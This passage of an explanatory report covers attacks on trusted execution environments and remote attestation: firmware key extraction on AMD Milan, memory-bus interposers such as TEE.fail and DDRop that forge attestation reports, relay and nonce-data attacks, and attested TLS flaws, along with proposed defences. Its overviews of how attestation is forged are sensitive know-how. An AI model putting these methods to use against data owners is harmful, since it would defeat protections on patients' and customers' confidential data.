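Version 2 of the firmware receives 16, from which it can calculate 62 and 61 and so sign as versions 1 and 0. AMD allows this because its certificate service needs time after each update to certify the new keys. To sign as version 3, the firmware would need 93, but it cannot work backwards from 16 with a real hash function. A real AMD chip runs a separate chain for each of the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the microcode, and each later chain starts from the result of the previous one.

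Anyone who learns the root seed can calculate every row of the table, including the rows for versions that AMD has not released yet.

In May 2026, AMD made public the first part of an attack by Shen and Qin that extracts this seed from Milan, the first generation of EPYC processors with SEV-SNP. This part, MilanLaunchy, let them run their own code on AMD's security processor. On Milan, AMD's signature covered the encrypted firmware, but nothing checked the decrypted code, so an attacker who interfered with the decryption key could change the code while the signature stayed valid.

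AMD had responded to the underlying flaw in 2021 by no longer distributing encrypted firmware and by raising the version number. But nobody can change the chip's built-in code after manufacture, and Milan does not stop an administrator from reinstalling an old boot loader. MilanLaunchy therefore still works on a downgraded Milan server. By itself it yields only the seed for the old version (61 in the toy example), because the chain of hashes protects the seeds for newer versions.

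The second part, BadFuse, got around the chain. After the chip reads the root seed from its fuses at start-up, the hardware blocks further reading of those fuses, but Shen and Qin found that it did not block writing. They used this in two independent attacks. In one, they made the chip accept firmware they had signed themselves and labeled as version 255. In the other, they worked out the seed from how changes to the fuses affected the attestation key. AMD had designed error checks that would have made such changes harder to hide, but these checks were switched off for the seed.

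An attacker with the root seed can sign reports for any firmware version. A hospital can't prevent this by raising its minimum version, because the attacker can forge a report with a higher one. The attack requires full control of the server's software and the ability to rewrite its stored firmware, but an ordinary server's remote management system is enough for that. A recipient who runs the server already has this level of control.

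AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that the 2021 update already addressed and that isn't possible on modern firmware. This is true of a server that keeps the modern firmware, but the attacker decides which firmware to install. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse separately in April 2026. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because BadFuse first requires MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw that was already public. That answer isn't convincing for Milan, because the flaw can't be removed from chips that customers already own, and BadFuse turns a contained problem into the loss of every version's keys.

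Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. The later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which stops MilanLaunchy. An attacker would need another way to run code on the security processors in these chips, and would then have to find out whether their fuses have the same weakness. Each chip has its own root seed, so extracting one does not reveal the others. But a recipient needs only one seed if its victims accept reports from any genuine AMD chip.

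Shen and Qin's proposed remedies, such as having the hardware block writes to the fuses, mainly help future processors. Because the certificate chain shows the processor family, a data owner can refuse all reports from existing Milan processors, but this would also exclude every honest recipient with a Milan server.

### Patches, new keys and revocation

When a flaw can be repaired, recovery usually takes four steps:

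1. The chip maker writes a patch, and the computer makers distribute it.
2. A patched machine reports a higher security version and signs with a new attestation key, which the old version cannot calculate.
3. Verifiers raise the minimum version they accept, and the chip maker revokes the certificates of keys that it knows to have leaked.
4. Data owners encrypt future data with new data keys, in case an attacker has copied the old ones.

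The third step makes the patch effective. AMD's newest report format also lists active repairs, so a verifier doesn't have to infer them from the version number. But the chip maker can revoke only the keys it knows were stolen, and an attacker has no reason to disclose a theft.

None of these steps can recall data that somebody has already decrypted. Suppose a hospital releases a record on 1 August under daily leases. A flaw becomes public on 9 August, and the consultant uses it to copy the record the next day. The hospital raises its minimum version on 12 August. The consultant's unpatched computer fails its next renewal and the approved viewer stops opening the record, but the copy stays readable indefinitely. The steps also can't protect encrypted data that an attacker stored earlier, if the attacker has the old key. Secret Network's new master secret protects later transactions, but anyone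 with the old secret can still read the earlier ones from the public blockchain.

To limit this damage, van Schaik and colleagues advise owners not to give every machine the same master key, and to plan how to cut off affected machines as soon as a flaw becomes public. For PowerDVD, they suggest dividing customers into small groups with different disc keys. If a pirated film appeared, CyberLink could then tell which group's key had leaked and revoke it for future discs.

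### The defenders' case

Researchers found most of these flaws and told the manufacturers before publishing them. Manufacturers also look for flaws themselves. AMD (2026), for example, released patches in February for problems that its own staff and outside auditors had found, including one in a debugging interface on the chip. Such patches are more useful with attestation than on ordinary servers, because a customer can check remotely that a machine has them.

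Many attacks also need considerable skill and a suitable victim. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) describes how a malicious hypervisor can recover the code of a secret program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. It assumes that the program runs on standard WebAssembly software, the attacker can identify this software, and the developers have not disguised the code. A cloud provider would risk its business by attacking customers this way, and most dishonest employees would not know how. A confidential virtual machine is still much better than an ordinary one for a hospital worried about those employees.

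These arguments are weaker when the recipient is the opponent. Many of the attacks require administrator rights, which the recipient already has. The recipient can also buy a vulnerable machine, leave it unpatched, and work on it in private for months. Attacks take less skill once someone has published the code, as happened with ÆPIC Leak. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* doesn't advise against using SGX, but recommends treating it as a way to make attacks harder and not as the only defense.

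The attacks with the most serious or typical consequences are:

| Attack | Affected products | Type of flaw | What an attacker gained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Intel SGX | Speculative execution | Enclave memory, sealing keys and attestation keys | Microcode and system updates |
| TPM-FAIL (2019) | Intel firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip | Timing | Signing keys | Firmware update and corrected chip |
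| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Intel SGX on several newer processors | Leftover data in the processor | Enclave memory and attestation keys | Microcode, which Intel's attestation service required only months later |
| CacheWarp (2023) | AMD SEV-SNP | Faulty instruction | Power to undo a guest's changes to memory | Microcode |
| Heckler (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX | Unexpected interrupts | Influence over programs in the guest | Linux updates and limits on interrupts |
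| EntrySign (2025) | AMD SEV-SNP | Weak signature check | Power to load malicious microcode | Microcode and firmware, visible in reports |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Unprotected moment at start-up | Power to change guest memory | Firmware |
| TDXRay (2026) | Intel TDX | Cache side channel | Users' prompts to a language model | Safer tokenizer code |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Unchecked decryption and writable fuses | Attestation keys for every firmware version | None for existing chips |

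## What can a recipient do who has physical access to the machine?

A recipient with physical access to a server can attach a device to its memory and use it to read secrets or forge attestation reports. Researchers published four attacks of this kind between September 2025 and September 2026. All four exploit a weakness in how existing processors encrypt their memory. Chip makers can fix most software flaws with updates, but no update can change how these processors encrypt memory.

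### What the chip makers exclude

Neither Intel nor AMD counts these attacks as failures of its products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a 28 October announcement about one of the attacks, Intel repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said the same day, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

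*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that memory encryption protects against someone who removes the memory modules and analyzes them elsewhere. The guarantees of trusted execution do not cover an interposer, a small device placed between a running processor and its memory to observe or disturb the traffic.

That may be acceptable for cloud computing, where the provider guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. Under a usage policy, however, the company that runs the chip is often the recipient, whom the policy is supposed to restrain. If the analytics company owns the server that processes the hospital's scans, the hospital's protection depends on the company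 not tampering with its own machine. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) notes that end users may likewise want to attack the enclaves in their own computers, because those enclaves protect licenses and other digital property from them.

### Why servers lost the stronger protection

Intel's original SGX, for desktops and laptops, mixed a changing number into the encryption at every write to memory. The same data therefore produced a different encrypted value each time, and the processor could detect when someone had put back an old value. Server processors encrypt with only the key and the memory address, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value, and an old value still decrypts correctly.

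In a toy example, a medical viewer stores the number of views the recipient has left at address 5. The processor encrypts each value by multiplying it by the sum of the key and the address, then taking the remainder after division by 97. The key is 31, so the processor multiplies the number of views by 36.

| Views left | Calculation | Encrypted value in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 × 36 = 360 | 69 |
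| 9 | 9 × 36 = 324 | 33 |
| 8 | 8 × 36 = 288 | 94 |

With real encryption, nobody can work back from 69 to 10 without the key. But an observer who knows that the count starts at 10 will know what 69 means whenever it reappears at this address. With enough known values, the observer can build a dictionary that translates encrypted values without breaking the encryption. It is simpler for an attacker who can also interfere with the traffic to block the write when the viewer tries to replace 69 with 33. The processor later reads 69 and decrypts it to 10, so the recipient never runs out of views.

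The older design prevented both attacks. Suppose the processor now gets its multiplier by adding the number of the write to the key and the address. For the first write, it multiplies by 37 and stores ten as 79. For the second, it multiplies by 38 and stores nine as 51. If an attacker blocks the second write, the processor decrypts the old 79 with the new multiplier and gets 71 instead of ten. The original SGX would also have detected that the stored value was out of date.

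This protection becomes harder to provide as memory grows, because the processor has to count the writes to every block. With 64-byte blocks, 512 MB contains about 8 million blocks and 1 TB about 17 billion. The chip has no room for so many counters, so most of them must sit in ordinary memory, where they need protection too, and checking them slows the machine down. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the repeating encryption as a step back that Intel took to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB per server. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption engine of current processors through microcode.

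### The attacks on older memory

The four attacks differ in the memory they work on and in whether the interposer only reads the traffic or also interferes with it:

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | Equipment | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects addresses |
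| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Blocks writes |

DDR5 is the memory in today's cloud servers, and DDR4 is the generation before it.

*WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) attributes the WireTap attack to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The attack extracted keys from SGX by exploiting repeated encrypted values. A program that signs a message may use pieces of a secret number to choose entries from a table. Constant-time code hides these choices from anyone who measures timing or watches memory addresses, but an observer who recognizes the encrypted form of each entry can still tell which one the program used and so recover the secret.

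One of the stolen secrets was an attestation key, which the researchers got in less than 45 minutes. According to The Hacker News (2025), they said that it would let an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the researchers used the key to forge a report, joined Secret Network's test network with it, and received the seed from which the network derives its keys. The researchers did not demonstrate WireTap on DDR5 or on confidential virtual machines.

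Battering RAM affects both SGX and SEV-SNP. Its interposer initially passes signals through unchanged, so a start-up check for manipulated memory modules would find nothing wrong. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker then flips a switch, and the device redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains that on AMD's chips, replaying the state of another confidential virtual machine gets around the launch measurement. Battering RAM does not work on DDR5, which uses a different format for memory commands.

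### TEE.fail

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended their WireTap attack to DDR5 memory and confidential virtual machines. They observed memory traffic for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000, and they argue that a hobbyist could do the same.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key from an Intel server with every security update installed. Intel certifies this key for each machine, and the key certifies the machine's attestation keys for SGX and TDX. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and use any computer to sign any report they liked. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the extraction took about 15 minutes, and a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest rating, "UpToDate". A hospital that rejects every unpatched machine would therefore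 have accepted the forged report.

The forged reports also defeated the protection of AI workloads. NVIDIA's graphics processors can issue their own attestations, which a data owner checks together with the report on the main processor. Because Chuang and colleagues could forge the TDX report, they were able to present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as theirs, without breaking the graphics processor or stealing its keys. They then ran a programming notebook and a language model's chat interface with no TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

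An option on AMD's newest servers hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory connection. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. An attacker with those keys could impersonate the service that used them. This result is less serious than the one on Intel because they did not obtain the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the attestation keys of Intel's SGX and TDX are more exposed because they are held in main memory.

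TEE.fail also required bulky equipment, and it worked only if the memory ran more slowly than normal, which somebody might notice.

### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) avoids those drawbacks with an interposer that runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. The parts cost $159 per device when ordered for ten devices, excluding development and assembly. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and one brief visit to the machine, and can do the rest without physical access.

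The interposer makes the memory module discard chosen writes without reporting an error to the processor, so the old data stay in place, as in the toy example. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues blocked writes to the protected tables that decide which memory a virtual machine may use. This let their own virtual machine reach any address, including where TDX keeps that machine's launch measurement. They overwrote the measurement with that of an approved program, and TDX signed a valid report containing the false value.

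Suppose the analytics company did this with software that contains a back door. The hospital's verifier would receive the right nonce, a genuine signature from a fully updated machine, and the expected measurement. It would then release the data key, and the company could copy every scan. The company wouldn't have stolen an attestation key, so Intel would have no leaked key to discover.

De Meulemeester and colleagues could also switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. They then copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings, leaving the owner no sign of the attack. This worked only in TDX's default mode. An optional mode with stronger integrity checks stops attackers from tampering with other virtual machines, but they can still forge measurements, because that only requires tampering with their own. DDRop also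 disturbs protected virtual machines on AMD's chips, but De Meulemeester and colleagues forged measurements only on Intel's.

### Are guarded data centers enough?

Cloud providers and their customers can reply that an attacker would first have to get into the building. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon and Microsoft run comparable facilities. Rezabek and colleagues add that a provider caught attacking its own customers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

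Flashbots, a research organization that works on the Ethereum blockchain, has a system called BuilderNet that assembles transactions into blocks inside TDX, so that the operators of the machines cannot see the transactions and trade ahead of them. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead without detection. Flashbots replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory instance. In the live system, operators may use only vetted clouds, and BuilderNet checks their attestation reports and compares their network addresses with a list.

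The reply holds for BuilderNet as it runs today, but only because BuilderNet limits operators to a list of approved clouds. Attestation alone would not keep out an operator who can tamper with the hardware, because a forged report would pass the check. Flashbots wants to open the system to more operators later, and it is first developing a way to prove that a machine is in an approved data center.

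How much a guarded building helps depends on who the attacker is. A technician or contractor who has a reason to open the server could install an interposer for TEE.fail or Battering RAM without the company's knowledge. Somebody could also install one during delivery, before the machine reaches the building. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, names data-center maintenance staff as one route to the hardware and says that the attack leaves no trace. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* therefore makes both attacks sound harder than they are when it argues that, because taking over the host's software is not enough, they require the host's owner to be malicious as an organization.

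The Ritual engineer thinks a physical attack in a large data center is hard to keep secret, because someone has to get the equipment past the guards, install it and retrieve the data. This argument is more convincing for TEE.fail, which uses bulky equipment, than for DDRop, where the attacker leaves a small board behind and collects the data through software.

A government could also compel access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list this among the ways an attacker might reach the hardware, and KU Leuven mentions large-scale surveillance of the kind that Edward Snowden revealed. In the United States, the government can use national security letters to demand records from companies and forbid them to tell their customers. It issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, according to the Ritual engineer. We can infer little from that number about how often a government might order a company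 to install an interposer, because the letters only demand records. But since companies can be forbidden to disclose such demands, a cloud provider's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't received one.

Spreading the work over many operators does not protect confidential data, because any operator who holds the secret can leak it. If ten operators held the same secret and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Having ten operators run the same calculation does help catch false results, since one honest operator is enough to expose them.

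### Proving who runs the machine

A hospital that trusts a particular data center still needs to know that its data will go there, and an ordinary attestation report does not show this. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the firmware of its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a TDX server in a basement could run that firmware and obtain a report that looks like one from Google's cloud. At the time of the essay, Google did not sign a statement that would let the hospital distinguish the two, although it was reportedly working on one. Microsoft's Azure already added its own signature.

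Several remedies use an identifier that is unique to each processor and appears in its attestation report or in the chip maker's certificates. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works as follows:

1. The organization that runs a data center reads the identifier of each of its processors and checks it against the chip maker's certificates.
2. It signs a certificate stating that the processor with this identifier belongs to it.
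3. A verifier first checks the attestation report in the usual way, then checks the organization's certificate.
4. The verifier compares the identifiers in the two. If they match, it accepts that the report came from one of the organization's machines.

This helps even if an attacker extracts a key from processor 4711 in a basement and uses it to forge a report. Intel's certificate ties that key to processor 4711, so the attacker cannot pass the machine off as processor 2050 in the data center. The organization can also withdraw its certificate when it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker. The additional check took about five milliseconds on SGX and TDX. TEE Anchor also supports SEV-SNP and Arm's confidential virtual machines, though Sakurai could test Arm support only in an emulator because the hardware was not yet available.

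Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement follows the same principle. The owner of a server signs an endorsement of the server's identifier, and verifiers look for that endorsement when they check a report. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which invalidates old endorsements. Intel now ships the mechanism with DCAP, but it covers only SGX and TDX. AMD's narrower option gives registered cloud providers a special attestation key that identifies the provider in each report.

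In their Proof of Cloud design, Rezabek and colleagues use a TPM as a second source of measurements. The data center's operator certifies the TPMs in its machines. The confidential virtual machine and the TPM each report the software that started, and the verifier checks that the two sets of measurements agree and come from the same physical machine. The design can detect malicious host software that tries to combine reports from different machines. Rezabek and colleagues built it for TDX on Google's cloud. SEV-SNP measures only the launch, so it does not yet offer the registers the design needs. The TPM also adds a delay of roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to Sakurai, and has its own vulnerabilities, such as the timing flaws that exposed signing keys in 2019.

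The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry instead. Its members confirm where a processor is, for example by visiting it, and a majority must approve each entry. This avoids relying on one operator's word, but the Ritual engineer doubts that people can inspect every processor in a large network.

All these remedies again require some trust in whoever runs the data center. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organization's machines and leaves the organization responsible for its own staff and suppliers. A certificate can therefore show the hospital who is responsible for a server, but not whether someone has attached something to it.

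The signature has to come from someone other than the recipient. TEE Anchor lets any organization certify its own machines, so the analytics company could sign a valid certificate for the server in its basement. That certificate would only confirm that the company physically controls the machine, which is what the hospital was worried about.

Blockchain networks have drawn a similar conclusion. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already checked who could run a machine, in addition to requiring a valid attestation report, or added such checks afterwards.

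### Which recipients can attestation still restrain?

Attestation works best against a recipient that rents its machine from someone else. If the analytics company processes the scans in a confidential virtual machine at an independent cloud provider, the company's staff can't attach anything to the server. The hospital can require the provider's signature as well as the attestation report. To break the policy, the company would need a software flaw or help from someone inside the data center.

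When a company has its own server room, attestation can still detect outdated or altered software and stop an employee who has administrator rights but no key to the room. It cannot restrain the company if management is willing to attack the hardware. An interposer costs a tiny fraction of what thousands of patient scans are worth, and the researchers have published DDRop's designs. The hospital's best response is to insist that the processing happen in a data center the company doesn't control.

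If the hospital has to accept such a recipient anyway, it can limit the damage. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure, so that a key stolen from any other processor would be useless.

The consultant's office desktop offers the least protection. Intel has discontinued SGX in consumer processors, and its replacement, TDX, is built for servers. The physician could instead keep the record on a rented confidential virtual machine and let the consultant view it over the network. The data key would never reach the desktop, and the limits on time and views would be enforced on a machine the consultant cannot physically open. After the permission ended, the consultant would have only the photographs they had taken of the screen, if any.

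Attestation also does little against a recipient company that owns the data center, as with the AI and keyboard services that run on the operator's own servers. The operator's signature adds no assurance if the user distrusts the operator or a government that can force it to cooperate. Researchers are working on chips meant to resist physical tampering without a trusted operator, but the Ritual engineer expects them to take years.

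## Can a genuine attestation report come from the wrong machine?

Yes, a dishonest recipient can forward the owner's challenge to another computer that runs the approved software, then present that computer's genuine report as its own. This is called a relay attack. Suppose the analytics company runs the approved program in a rented confidential virtual machine but uses an ordinary server to request the hospital's scans. The hospital sends a nonce, the server forwards it to the virtual machine, and the virtual machine returns a signed report with the right measurement and nonce. Every signature is valid, so the hospital may send the scans to the ordinary server.

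Bryan Parno called this problem the cuckoo attack in 2008. In his version, malware on a user's computer forwards the user's challenge to an attacker-controlled machine with a genuine TPM. The user then trusts the infected computer because of a report from the other machine's TPM.

### Why a fresh nonce is not enough

A nonce rules out old reports but doesn't stop a relay, because the honest machine produces a new report in response to the hospital's own nonce. The report must therefore also cover a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the protected software.

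In a toy example, the hospital's nonce is 42, the honest machine's public key is 17 and the company's public key is 23. The hash is the remainder when the nonce followed by the key is divided by 97, so it is 46 for the honest machine's key (from 4217) and 52 for the company's (from 4223).

| Message or check | Report contains only the nonce | Report contains the hash of nonce and key |
|---|---|---|
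| Hospital to company | 42 | 42 |
| Company to honest machine | 42 | 42 |
| Honest machine to company | Signed report with 42 | Signed report with 46, and key 17 |
| Company to hospital | The same report, and key 23 | The same report, and key 23 |
| Hospital's check | Finds 42 and accepts | Expects 52, finds 46 and refuses |

In the right-hand column, the company could pass on key 17 instead. The hospital would then accept the report, but only the honest machine could decrypt the data key, and the approved program on that machine would enforce the policy. The company gains nothing unless it also has the matching private key.

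### Nonce-data attacks on TPMs

A TPM signs whatever value a program supplies as a nonce, whether it is a random number or a hash with a special meaning. Wagner shows how a recipient can exploit this against IDSCP, a protocol that protects usage control in data exchanges between companies. In IDSCP, two programs open an encrypted connection, and each must then return a report containing the hash of the other's nonce and certificate.

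Suppose an enforcement point is about to query a decision point on whether a use of the data is allowed. Its nonce is 42 and its certificate is 17, so the attestation report should contain 46.

1. The recipient's attack program connects to the enforcement point, pretending to be the decision point, and receives the nonce.
2. It calculates 46 and sends this number as an ordinary nonce to a different application on the decision point's computer.
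3. That application requests a TPM report containing 46 and returns it.
4. The attack program forwards the report. The enforcement point finds the right TPM, the right measurements and the right hash, so it accepts the connection.

The attack program can now answer every request with "allow". The attack needs another application that answers attestation requests on that computer. An administrator who has the enforcement point's private key for the connection doesn't need this other application, because they can impersonate the enforcement point and get the report from the decision point itself.

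Wagner compared 14 proposals for TPM attestation. Nine were vulnerable to nonce-data attacks or to administrators who knew long-term keys or passwords, and two more set up no encrypted connection. Of the remaining three, two needed an older type of TPM and one attested only one side.

Wagner's protocol, MSCP, keeps keys out of the nonce field. In one variant, the TPM creates a temporary key pair for each connection and signs a statement containing the public key, the nonce and the current register values. The private key never leaves the chip. In a faster variant, ordinary software creates the key pair and adds the public key's hash to a spare TPM register, which the report lists separately from the nonce. The software must prevent outsiders from writing to that register. Wagner used an automated prover to reproduce the attack on IDSCP and show that it fails against MSCP. On a common TPM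 chip, connecting took 502 milliseconds with IDSCP's method, 570 with the faster variant and 1,150 with the variant that keeps the private key in the TPM.

Programs on the same machine have another defense, because an SGX processor can give two enclaves a key that no other machine can calculate. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses such a key when an enclave needs to check the ordinary application that calls it. A second enclave supplies evidence about the application, and the key shows that this evidence did not come from an unaltered copy on another machine. A distant hospital cannot share that key, so it still depends on the binding in the report.

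### Attested TLS and diversion

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. The connection opens with an exchange called the handshake, in which the client and server each send a temporary public value called a key share. Both use these values to calculate the same secret. The server signs the exchange with the private key for its certificate, and both sides then derive the keys that encrypt the application's data. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so a hospital can check the software and open the connection in one procedure.

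Some attestation designs lose the usual check of a server's identity. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, told an IETF group that a proposed standard broke TLS's authentication of the server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) explains that this proposal and Intel's RA-TLS send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. Sardar (2025) notes that the other server may be in the same data center or a different one.

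If that server is sound, it still enforces the policy, although the hospital may have broken a rule about where its data can go. Diversion is much worse if the attacker can read the other server's memory. Sardar and colleagues warn that an attacker could use one compromised TEE anywhere in the world to break the security of all attested TLS connections.

### Seven bindings and CVE-2026-33697

*Intra-handshake.fail*, a paper by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet accepted at the ESORICS 2026 conference, reports that relay attacks remain possible even after developers fix diversion. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. The researchers used ProVerif, which searches protocol models for attacks, to test seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection during the handshake. The report could contain the client's TLS nonce,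 a separate attestation nonce, a value calculated from the client's first message, the server's public key, or one of three combinations of the last three items.

None of the seven was secure. The server produces the report before the keys for application data exist, so the report cannot contain anything derived from them.

What the attacker must control depends on the binding. If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker needs to intercept the connection and get an answer from a genuine machine, as in the left-hand column of the toy example. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, and the attack goes like this:

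1. The attacker intercepts the client's first message and forwards its nonce to the genuine server.
2. The genuine server returns a report that covers the nonce and its public key.
3. The attacker sends this report to the client with a key share of their own, and signs the exchange with the stolen private key.
4. The client finds a valid report and a matching signature, and encrypts its data with keys that the attacker also has.

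The attack works because the report vouches for the key that signs the exchange but not for the key share that determines the encryption.

The vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on confidential data. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel attack to get the private key. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker would normally have to steal it while the client waits.

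Sardar and colleagues consider other routes, such as malicious provisioning or a key that the attacker can predict. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while signaling success, and an attestation report wouldn't show that software had used those numbers to generate a key. This flaw might make a key predictable, but it isn't a demonstrated attack on an attested TLS product.

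They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because its flaw has a higher severity score than many hardware attacks. That comparison is weak because TEE.fail has no score at all, yet it can extract keys from protected memory, which is one way to carry out the relay. A simpler mistake in Cocos AI looks more dangerous in practice, since an attacker would presumably not need to steal a key to exploit it. In August 2026, its developers disclosed that the software could accept SEV-SNP reports whose binding field was empty or missing, a flaw with a severity score of 9.1.

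### Replies from vendors and the IETF

Cocos AI's developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, accept the analysis. In *TLS and TEEs*, they say that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but agree that its security should not depend entirely on that assumption. They plan to tie the report more closely to the handshake and then investigate attestation after the handshake.

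Edgeless Systems, whose product Contrast also puts a nonce and a public key in the report, published an advisory about relay attacks in July 2026. In September, another vendor, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) reports that Meta's Private Processing used only the client's TLS nonce and that a review by the security company Trail of Bits missed the problem. Meta's updated specification uses a separate nonce and the public key, but in September Sardar and colleagues still considered both Meta's service and Contrast vulnerable.

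Press reports, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), presented the problem more broadly. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, correctly replies that the flaw lies in one way of combining attestation with a connection, not in the hardware or in attestation itself. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative that attests each enclave first, gives those that pass a shared secret, and uses the secret to set up connections.

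In a diversion attack, the other machine runs the approved software in a genuine TEE, so it can pass attestation and receive the secret too. This contradicts Van Lare's claim that the method makes diversion impossible because an impostor cannot pass attestation. If the machine's owner extracts the secret, they can impersonate every other enclave that shares it. Handing over the secret also requires a sound binding, or an attacker could relay that step.

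The IETF's working group for attested connections, SEAT, is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter, according to Sardar. The IETF official who oversees it asked for a thorough study of attestation during the handshake. The developers of one vulnerable draft withdrew it in July 2026. A successor combines attestation during the handshake with further attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues say this may prevent relays but makes the attestation during the handshake unnecessary. Their own document is also a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

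They recommend attesting only after the handshake, when the report can include a value derived from the finished connection's keys. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine server, each with different keys. The server's report therefore doesn't match the client's connection, even if the attacker has stolen the signing key. The client must hold back its data until the check succeeds. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this method. The method also suits leases, because the owner can request new reports without opening a new connection.

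### Endpoint-substitution relays

A relay can go unnoticed for a long time if the attacker passes each request to the real service. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay. The hospital sends a scan to a machine the attacker can read, the attacker forwards it to the genuine analysis service, and the hospital receives the correct result.

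Gu and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can use a genuine report to pass off the wrong machine as the right one. Both require the attacker to pass any check of the service's identity, usually with a stolen certificate key. In the first, the attacker also needs a protected machine that the client's policy accepts and from which they can recover the data. In the second, they need a copy of the secret that lets the genuine machine read requests, and can then use an ordinary computer.

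In several older designs, one long-lived key serves both purposes, so an attacker who steals that certificate key needs nothing else. Apple's Private Cloud Compute separates the two purposes. An attacker with Apple's service credential would still need an Apple-authorized machine or a server's decryption key, and Apple replaces those keys periodically.

Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, ties the report to the server's key share for the current connection:

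1. The client sends its first TLS message, and the server answers with a new key share.
2. An observer program inside the confidential virtual machine confirms that this key share belongs to an active connection there. It then requests a report containing the key share's hash.
3. A gate on the client's computer holds back outgoing data while the client compares this hash with the key share it received.
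4. If the hashes match and the report meets the client's policy, the gate opens. Otherwise it discards the data.

If an attacker with the stolen certificate key sends their own key share, no genuine report will match it. If they forward the server's key share instead, they can't calculate the encryption keys.

Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding needs a shared secret to prevent relays. TLSLatch uses only the public key share, so its security depends on the observer, the guest's kernel and the TLS software to keep the matching private value inside the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues prove it secure under those assumptions against an attacker who has only the certificate key. The proof covers new, full handshakes, but not the shortcuts that TLS offers for resuming earlier connections.

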